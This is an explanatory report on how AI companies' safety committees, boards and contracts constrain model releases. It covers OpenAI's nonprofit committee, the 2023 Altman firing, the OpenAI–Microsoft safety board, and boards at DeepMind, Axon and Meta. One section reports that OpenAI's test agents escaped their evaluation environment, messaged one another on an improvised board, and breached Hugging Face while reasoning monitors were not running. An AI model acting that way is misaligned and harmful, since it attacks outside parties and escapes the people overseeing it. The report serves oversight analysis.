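Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, the nonprofit must give the Attorney General's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count until it includes all material facts, and the office can hire experts to study it at the nonprofit's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every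 quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit board's committees must be available twice a year. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

None of this gives an attorney general a veto over a release. OpenAI does not have to notify either office before it launches a model, and it could release several between two quarterly meetings. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, because its members would then have breached their duties to the charity. That seems right in principle, but to stop a launch, an office would have to learn of the danger, show why the committee acted as it did and persuade a judge before the launch date. A lawsuit after the release is more realistic, and the prospect of one may make committee members more careful.

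Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the California agreement, so the attorney general's office would have to enforce most of it through the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit and the company are hard to tell apart even in the agreement itself, which a deputy general counsel of one of OpenAI's operating companies signed for the nonprofit.

### Terms that remain unpublished

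Outsiders can read the agreement and the company's certificate of incorporation, but not the documents that would show how the veto works day to day. In a review of the restructuring's first ten months, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose several of these documents.

| Unpublished document | What it would settle |
| --- | --- |
| The nonprofit board's resolution of September 2024 | The full list of the committee's powers |
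| The contract between the nonprofit and the company | Which actions need approval, and what happens if the committee does not answer |
| The support and services agreement | What staff and access the company provides |
| The conflict-of-interest policy | When a director must stand aside |

The mission-only rule and the approval right both depend on the phrase "safety and security", and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets that phrase. If the company treats a decision as commercial, the rule and the right might not apply. At least one outsider, California's attorney general, has a right to see the contract.

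### The committee's record

Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since 2024. Shortly after the restructuring, he said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the committee could request delays until the company had met certain conditions. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. He also said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

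Kolter gave more detail under oath in May 2026, in a lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

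This is good evidence that the committee's power is real, because it comes from sworn testimony about particular decisions. If a request for more data held up a launch, OpenAI was, at least in those cases, waiting for the committee to finish and did not treat its silence as consent.

The testimony leaves out most of the information needed to judge how well the committee used its power. Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, and the public does not know whether OpenAI made the models safer in the meantime. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee's authority, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. The committee is not publicly known to have refused a release that management was determined to make. OpenAI also had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit was doing its job, though that is no reason to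 think the testimony untrue.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. KQED explained that OpenAI had told them to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. The incident was a failure of internal testing and no release was under consideration, so the committee's clearest power, to halt a release, was of no use.

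Not For Private Gain gives a chronology, based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, of what people inside the company knew beforehand. By May 12, agents working on separate tasks had begun to exchange messages on an improvised message board. A team noticed this that month but did not understand its significance. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, after a repair.

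At any of these points, a committee that oversees "model development" might have wanted to ask questions, and the approval right might even have let it insist on a pause. But it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Kolter's right to information would not have guaranteed that he found out, because it covers what reaches the company's board, and news of a message board that one team thinks unimportant is unlikely to reach the directors.

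Even with full access to what OpenAI's managers knew, the safety committee would not have learned of the attack in time. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's tests. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. The automated monitors that read the models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations. To find out in time, the committee would have needed its own people inside the company, checking whether the monitoring worked.

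The safety committee does not seem to have its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may have meant only that the nonprofit does no such research. But his remark is consistent with the committee relying on the company's staff. They know the models best, and clause 13 lets the nonprofit call on them, but they report to the managers whose decisions the committee is supposed to judge.

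OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI. It said its safety committee would oversee the investigation, published a technical report, and acknowledged that it needed stronger monitoring during internal testing. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained access to other organisations' systems, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

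Within weeks, on September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework did not yet specify safeguards for such a model. OpenAI had promised in August to update it and adopt new safeguards, and in the meantime it paused some of Astra's training and testing. OpenAI's critics replied that a company should write such rules before it needs them.

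OpenAI released Astra in early September. The safety committee has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, so it presumably approved this one. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety. The committee may have examined Astra thoroughly and attached strict conditions, but an outsider cannot tell such an approval from a hurried one.

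The incident was also the first serious test for the attorneys general. In early September, California's Rob Bonta opened an investigation and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' summary of a Politico report, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). States without an agreement of this kind had already acted publicly. Fifteen demanded answers in early August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. California has the additional power to ask whether the nonprofit carried out its own duties, so its investigation may reveal what the committee knew, if the findings become public.

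### How independent is the committee?

At the time of the restructuring, all eight of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Those seven included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who had left the safety committee in 2024. The committee consisted of Kolter and three of the seven.

OpenAI says it chose this overlap to avoid "fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success "advance together". This reasoning has some merit. Directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans, and they can follow up a safety decision at company meetings where Kolter has no vote. Two wholly separate boards might fight each other, or the nonprofit's board might learn of the company's plans too late.

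Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious people struggle to serve two organisations with competing interests. If the directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to dismiss them is useless, because they would have to dismiss themselves. As a modest remedy, the agreement requires them to take annual training on their duties to each board. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told CalMatters that he hoped for "a truly independent body". EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted the state to go further and make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to a separate organisation.

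The mission-only rule resolves part of this objection. On safety questions, a director has the same legal duty on both boards, and that duty does not include investors' returns. But the directors' incentives still conflict, because the same people must decide in one meeting whether the company can afford its growth and in another whether its next product is too dangerous to sell. They may also have to decide whether a question counts as a safety question or a business one.

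Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez, CEO of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, CEO of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Both banks are significant enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, adds that Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI, and that the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. OpenAI counts both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent.

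The nonprofit has a financial interest of its own. Its stake and its rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. About $140 billion of this was existing equity. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $1.4 billion on paper, more than the $1 billion minimum it said in March 2026 it would spend over the next year. It also has a warrant that brings it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee. OpenAI sees the warrant as a way to give the nonprofit more money as the company grows. On a plain reading of the mission-only rule, the committee may not consider any of these sums, since the nonprofit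 is itself a stockholder, but its members still know the figures.

### The second nonprofit-only director

The agreement required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director besides Kolter who served only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He is a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models.

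Christiano is unlikely to underrate the danger as a member of the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee itself is hard to judge by that standard because it publishes so little.

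His appointment changes the numbers only slightly. The nonprofit now has eleven directors, and nine of them also serve on the company's board, up from seven a year earlier. If nobody has left the safety committee, three of its five members sit on both boards. Those three could outvote Kolter and Christiano if the committee decides by majority.

OpenAI could have reduced the overlap more by having one of the seven give up a seat at the company. It had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the nonprofit's board, and the California text refers to a "current" director, which seems to mean someone already on the board in 2025. Delaware's version just requires two nonprofit-only directors, which OpenAI has. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which calls the appointment "the bare minimum", accepts that it met the requirement.

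### The annual report and a stock listing

The company must also publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. It had published none by September 2026. The first was due around the end of October, and it is unclear whether it has appeared. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover when and why the committee had used its powers, what resources the committee had, and what it had learned of the incidents before July. The agreement requires none of these details. The Fletcher School points out that the board of a public benefit corporation has wide discretion over how it weighs different interests and what it reports. The company could therefore publish a report on time without revealing anything new about the committee's work.

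A stock listing might reveal more about the committee's powers, because OpenAI would first have to publish a prospectus. The prospectus would probably describe those powers, since investors will want to know who can stop the company from selling its main product. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a good deal about the Trust. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and its finance chief told staff in August that the company aimed to list by 2027, according to the research firm Sacra. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety.

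A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the Class N rights last as long as the nonprofit holds the shares. If the listing required a material reduction in those rights, the nonprofit would have to give California 21 days' notice and then consent. But the committee's approval right depends on the unpublished contract, so outsiders cannot check whether it would survive a listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both would continue.

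New shares would also dilute the nonprofit's ordinary stake, which helps protect directors from removal by other stockholders. If the stake fell from 26% to 20%, those stockholders would need about 83% of their own votes to remove a director, instead of 90%. That would still be very hard to reach, especially once thousands of funds and individuals own the shares. The greater pressure would probably come from the share price. If the committee delayed a major model once the company was listed, the price could fall within hours, and nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors would also have to answer to the company's investors for the loss.

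## What happened when OpenAI's board and Microsoft used their powers?

OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the company's chief executive long before the 2025 restructuring. Its board used that power to fire Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and took him back five days later. In the same period, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before their release. The joint board has come closer than any other arrangement in the AI industry to requiring two parties' consent, but OpenAI insiders later described several occasions when one company or the other seemed to bypass it.

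Much of the detail about both comes from Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. He argued that Altman and his colleagues, with Microsoft's help, had abandoned the nonprofit's mission in order to make money. According to Ruwitch (2026), Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, the for-profit company dismantled, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dismissed.

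Musk lost his case against OpenAI on May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a nine-person advisory jury found he had sued too late, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reported that one of Musk's lawyers responded to the verdict with the word "Appeal", though his legal team told the court it had not yet decided whether to appeal.

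The outcome of the case depended on a deadline, so the court never had to decide whose account of 2023 was right. The witnesses spoke under oath, which makes their testimony better evidence than anonymous press accounts. But many had taken sides in the events they described, and Musk owns a competing AI business.

### The decision to dismiss Altman

OpenAI's board had clear authority to act. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's work. According to Piedmont Exedra's report on the eighth day of the trial, he said a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

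Four directors voted to fire Altman and none voted against, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came from outside the company. The four also removed Brockman from the board.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo using a form of disappearing email. He said in his pretrial testimony, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find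 a way to make them disappear".

The former directors say they acted because they could no longer oversee the company. McCauley had joined the board believing that OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors, but that structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. Toner said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, supported part of this account. She described Altman telling one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

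In an internal memo the next day, OpenAI gave a different explanation, blaming a "breakdown in communication" and ruling out "malfeasance", according to a headline on The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. Almost two years later, OpenAI's lawyers used Sutskever's deposition to suggest that the board had been careless. He agreed that the process was "rushed" and thought the directors' inexperience in board matters was the reason. Much of Sutskever's own memo repeated what Murati had told him, and he had not checked several of the claims with the people they concerned.

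OpenAI's lawyer also asked about Toner's connections to Anthropic. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board.

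Both accounts could be largely true. The directors may have had good reason to distrust Altman and still have prepared badly for the consequences of firing him. The evidence that they acted hastily doesn't show that they lacked the right to do so.

### The five days that followed

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury that he had no advance notice of the dismissal, Courthouse News reported. By the next day, investors were trying to get Altman reinstated, and Altman was discussing starting a new AI venture. That same day, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers draw up papers for a company that would take in OpenAI's departing staff, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Early on November 20, he announced that Altman, Brockman and others would join Microsoft. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and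 hundreds said they would leave.

In a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives said that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case. He joined the vote to reinstate Altman and later called it "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt to save the company.

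With Altman and Brockman off the board, the three outside directors were a majority of the four who remained, so they could have kept Altman out even after Sutskever changed his mind. They gave way because of what they expected to happen to OpenAI if they refused.

### Why a lawful decision failed

The staff had the most leverage. A board can replace a chief executive, but it cannot make several hundred researchers and engineers stay, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. Many of them also stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI fell apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined in 2022, had vested equity worth about $1.7 million when he left in 2024, which was most of what he owned, according to a New York Times story in the NZ Herald. Loyalty to Altman and anger at a poorly explained decision probably mattered too.

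Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, the supercomputers to run it, and a right to place 20 of its own full-time employees inside OpenAI. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much of the same work. Microsoft could therefore put heavy pressure on the board without having a vote on it.

Microsoft also had a financial reason to act quickly. In January 2023 its president had sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment, GeekWire reported from the trial. But Nadella said the job offers were meant to keep staff, who were planning to quit en masse, from starting a separate company or scattering to other employers. He also said he could not get a straight answer from OpenAI's board about why it had fired Altman.

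A clear public explanation might have won the directors some support. Secrecy had let them reach a vote but left them without allies. They had not prepared Microsoft, and most of the staff did not know about the memo. The nonprofit also had few people to make its case. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026. The directors had to rely on the company's executives to keep the company running, and those executives wanted Altman back.

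Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to back down. If the board had held firm, the same people would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, where Nadella said his responsibility was to shareholders. This is a version of the argument from competition, except that the staff and Microsoft could make it true by their own choices.

Delaying a model is much less drastic than firing a popular chief executive. Few employees would resign over a month's wait, which may help explain why, according to Kolter's later testimony, the safety committee's requests for delay met no resistance. But if the committee refused outright to release a model that the company's finances depended on, staff and investors could use the same kinds of leverage again.

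### A board that Microsoft helped to choose

Nover recounts in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* that most of the old directors left. Toner and McCauley were among them, while D'Angelo stayed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

Altman and other insiders asked Nadella for his views on possible replacement directors. He objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and she later joined the board. Nadella stressed in court that the board could have ignored him.

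That is legally true, but the chief executive whom the board had just tried to remove was consulting Microsoft, the company's largest investor, about who should oversee him. Microsoft opposed two candidates for commercial reasons, and it gained this influence without any formal right to appoint a director. The nonprofit kept its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but new directors knew that the last attempt had failed.

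### The joint Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board had the narrower task of reviewing particular models. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the process in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required one. They jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed review before its first release or before a later deployment in other products. Staff documented in detail the risks they had found and the steps they had taken, sometimes including tests by third parties. The reviewers also examined what the model could do. Microsoft said several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process, and that it ran a separate safety review of its own products afterwards.

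The paper does not identify the joint board's members, give its voting rule or explain what happened if members disagreed. It also does not state that a release had to wait for approval, although former staff and a Microsoft spokesperson have both described the board, or its predecessor, as approving models. The board had a shared veto if each company needed the other's agreement, but it was only an advisory panel if either could go ahead after a review. Microsoft also had a contractual right to participate in OpenAI's "major decisions" about commercialising the technology, but the testimony about that right does not show that Microsoft could block a release.

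Kokotajlo described the best-known failure to the New York Times. He said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that Microsoft did this without the joint board's approval. According to him, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

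Microsoft at first disputed this. In June 2024, its spokesperson Frank Shaw said that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. Microsoft had told Semafor in February 2023, for the article *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". Those tests could not have used GPT-4 at the start, but Microsoft could have changed the model later.

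Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but it has some support. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes a GPT-4 test in India that lacked the joint board's approval, and adds that Altman did not tell the nonprofit's directors about it. Hagey drew on insiders, who may have included Kokotajlo or people he had spoken to, so the two accounts may not be independent. Still, the test probably took place without approval. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" does not fit easily with Microsoft's earlier claim that the joint board's process dated from 2021. Perhaps the arrangement was still informal in 2022, which would have made it easier to overlook.

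The India test was small, but it matters because the joint board could still have acted when it learned of the problem. If Kokotajlo is right, the board had evidence that the product was misbehaving before the wider launch, yet let the launch proceed. Both companies had reasons to hurry. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing, according to Business Standard (2023), and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Each company could in theory restrain the other, but both had a stake in the launch.

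Two other episodes concern OpenAI's own conduct. According to Hagey, Altman told the nonprofit's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors seem to have had no routine way to check such claims, though a single message to them from the joint board would have exposed the error.

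The third episode involved GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism reported. Sutskever's memo had a section on what seems to be the same dispute, about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. But Sutskever admitted that he had never asked Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review after all. Schizer testified that, if the claims were true, the directors could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. The court did not decide whether the claims were true.

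It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. The companies did not mention it when they announced new terms for their partnership in October 2025 and April 2026. A later submission in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, apparently Microsoft's, describes a Frontier Governance Framework that requires further review and safeguards before models with high or critical risk are deployed. The companies now have less reason to share decisions about releases, because Microsoft can develop its most advanced AI without OpenAI, and OpenAI can sell its products through other cloud providers. The nonprofit's safety committee now reviews OpenAI's releases, and Microsoft has no seat on it.

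### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft also gave the nonprofit's board a power that it is not known to have used. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only technology from before OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The board was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, so in principle it could stop Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from commercialising OpenAI's most powerful systems.

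OpenAI's public definition of AGI as AI that outperforms people at most work was too vague for a contract worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies changed the terms.

| Terms from | Who would decide that OpenAI had reached AGI | What would change for Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | OpenAI | No rights to the technology that followed |
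| 2023 | OpenAI, under a test based on about $100 billion of profits | No rights to the technology that followed |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify its declaration | Exclusive rights and revenue payments would end, but rights to models and products would last through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Apparently nobody | Apparently nothing |

According to The Information, the 2023 test required systems able to generate $100 billion, the maximum total profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. This made the clause far less threatening to Microsoft, which would lose its rights only when OpenAI could pay it nearly everything it was due. But a model could be extremely dangerous long before it could earn that much.

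OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, because the declaration would end its revenue payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft had a reason to resist for as long as possible. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced, OpenAI had to declare AGI and the expert panel had to verify the declaration, so neither company could settle the question alone. The announcement left out who would choose the experts and what evidence they would see. If OpenAI never declared AGI, the panel would apparently have nothing to decide.

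Even a positive finding by the panel would not have stopped a release. It would have changed who owed money to whom, ended some exclusive rights, and ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods unless that access had already expired in 2030. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now extended past AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", so the nonprofit had given up most of what the original clause protected. Schizer argued at the trial that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2025 deal without properly assessing what it received in return. Microsoft's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission it could not afford.

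In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments would now run through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, which seems the most natural reading, although the full contract is not public. The panel had existed on paper for six months, and there is no public sign that it ever considered a declaration. OpenAI and Microsoft could remove it by agreement because it was a term of their own contract, and no outside party had a known right to object.

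## How did outside boards fare at other technology companies?

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body, can overrule the company on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, but Meta writes the rules that the Board applies. Google and Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, set up outside boards that could only give advice, and neither board lasted. Google reportedly made a much bigger promise to the AI company DeepMind, similar to the AGI clause in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft.

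### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders wanted Google's money and computing power but did not want Google to control whatever they built. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to an article in the magazine 1843 that 9to5Google summarised. The contract was supposed to keep Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and to give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

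On paper this went further than OpenAI's clause, which would only have cut off Microsoft's rights to the technology. But the companies did not say who sat on the ethics board. All three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on it. If they were, the board was hardly an outside body and was partly a way for DeepMind's managers to keep control. Its authority over AGI would also have had no effect until someone built AGI.

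The founders presumably thought this was too little, because DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for more independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. DeepMind's proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. Google replied that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. It ended the talks in late April 2021 and planned for an ethics board, made up mostly of Google executives, to review DeepMind's work. Two years later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group.

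Google's objection was reasonable for an owner, since it would have kept paying for research it no longer controlled. The founders had more leverage before the sale, when they could still turn Google down. Afterwards they depended on it for salaries and computers, and each year of funding strengthened Google's argument.

### Google's council and Axon's board

In March 2019, while DeepMind was still seeking independence, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Just over a week after announcing the council, Google dissolved it before it could give any advice, and needed nobody's consent to do so. Unlike DeepMind's ethics board, the council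 was made up of outsiders whose names were public, but it had no power.

Axon's AI ethics board also had only advisory power, but it worked with the company for about four years. Its dozen members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists several results of the board's work, including Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition off its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. The decision on facial recognition probably cost Axon some sales. Smith (2025), who runs the company, recalls in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that police agencies wanted the technology in 2019 and Axon turned them down.

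Axon's relationship with its ethics board broke down over a drone armed with a Taser, the company's electroshock weapon. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot study. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need. On June 2, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a far larger plan to station the drones in schools and other public places and connect them to constant camera surveillance.

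The ethics board had never considered that use. Barry Friedman, its former chair, said he had "begged" Smith to consult the members first, as their operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). As with OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, managers in a hurry seem to have bypassed a required review.

Nine of the twelve members resigned on June 6, and Axon paused the project the same day. The week before, Smith had said he was pressing ahead, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations led Axon to pause the project when the 8–4 vote had not, probably because they were public and came while the company was already under criticism.

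The project continued after the pause. In April 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. By then it had not shipped any Taser drones, but it had replaced the ethics board with an advisory council. One of Axon's executive vice presidents leads the council, which reviews "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found no public reports from the council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

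Members of an advisory body can resign in protest only once, and the nine who resigned from Axon's board lost their access to the company's plans. They had valued that access because it let them warn lawmakers and the public about products still in development.

Axon's restraint on facial recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025, about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that check faces against a watch list of roughly 7,000 people, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Smith says the technology has become much more accurate, and he may be right. Friedman wants to see Axon's evaluations, which the company has not published. When the board gave its advice in 2019, it had no right to judge when the problem had been solved, so Axon made that judgement itself.

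### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

Meta's Oversight Board, which started work in 2020, has binding authority and its own funding, unlike Axon's board. Its members are mostly academics, former journalists and people from civil society groups. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a post that Meta removed or left up. Meta can also refer cases, and the Board chooses which ones to take.

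Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), rulings on particular pieces of content bind Meta, but recommendations about its policies do not. The board's bylaws (2025) add deadlines.

| | Ruling on a post | Recommendation or policy opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Whether the post stays up, comes down or carries a warning | Meta's rules and how it enforces them |
| Binding on Meta? | Yes, unless compliance could break the law | No |
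| Meta's deadline | Seven days to carry it out | 60 days to respond in public |

After a ruling, Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context. It decides for itself whether it has the technical capacity to act on them, so a ruling can affect one post or many.

The Board has no authority over much of what Meta does. The bylaws exclude private messages, WhatsApp, items for sale on Marketplace and decisions about intellectual property. Advertisements are on a list of things that users might be able to appeal "in the future". The charter limits the Board to a list of powers that does not include approving new products.

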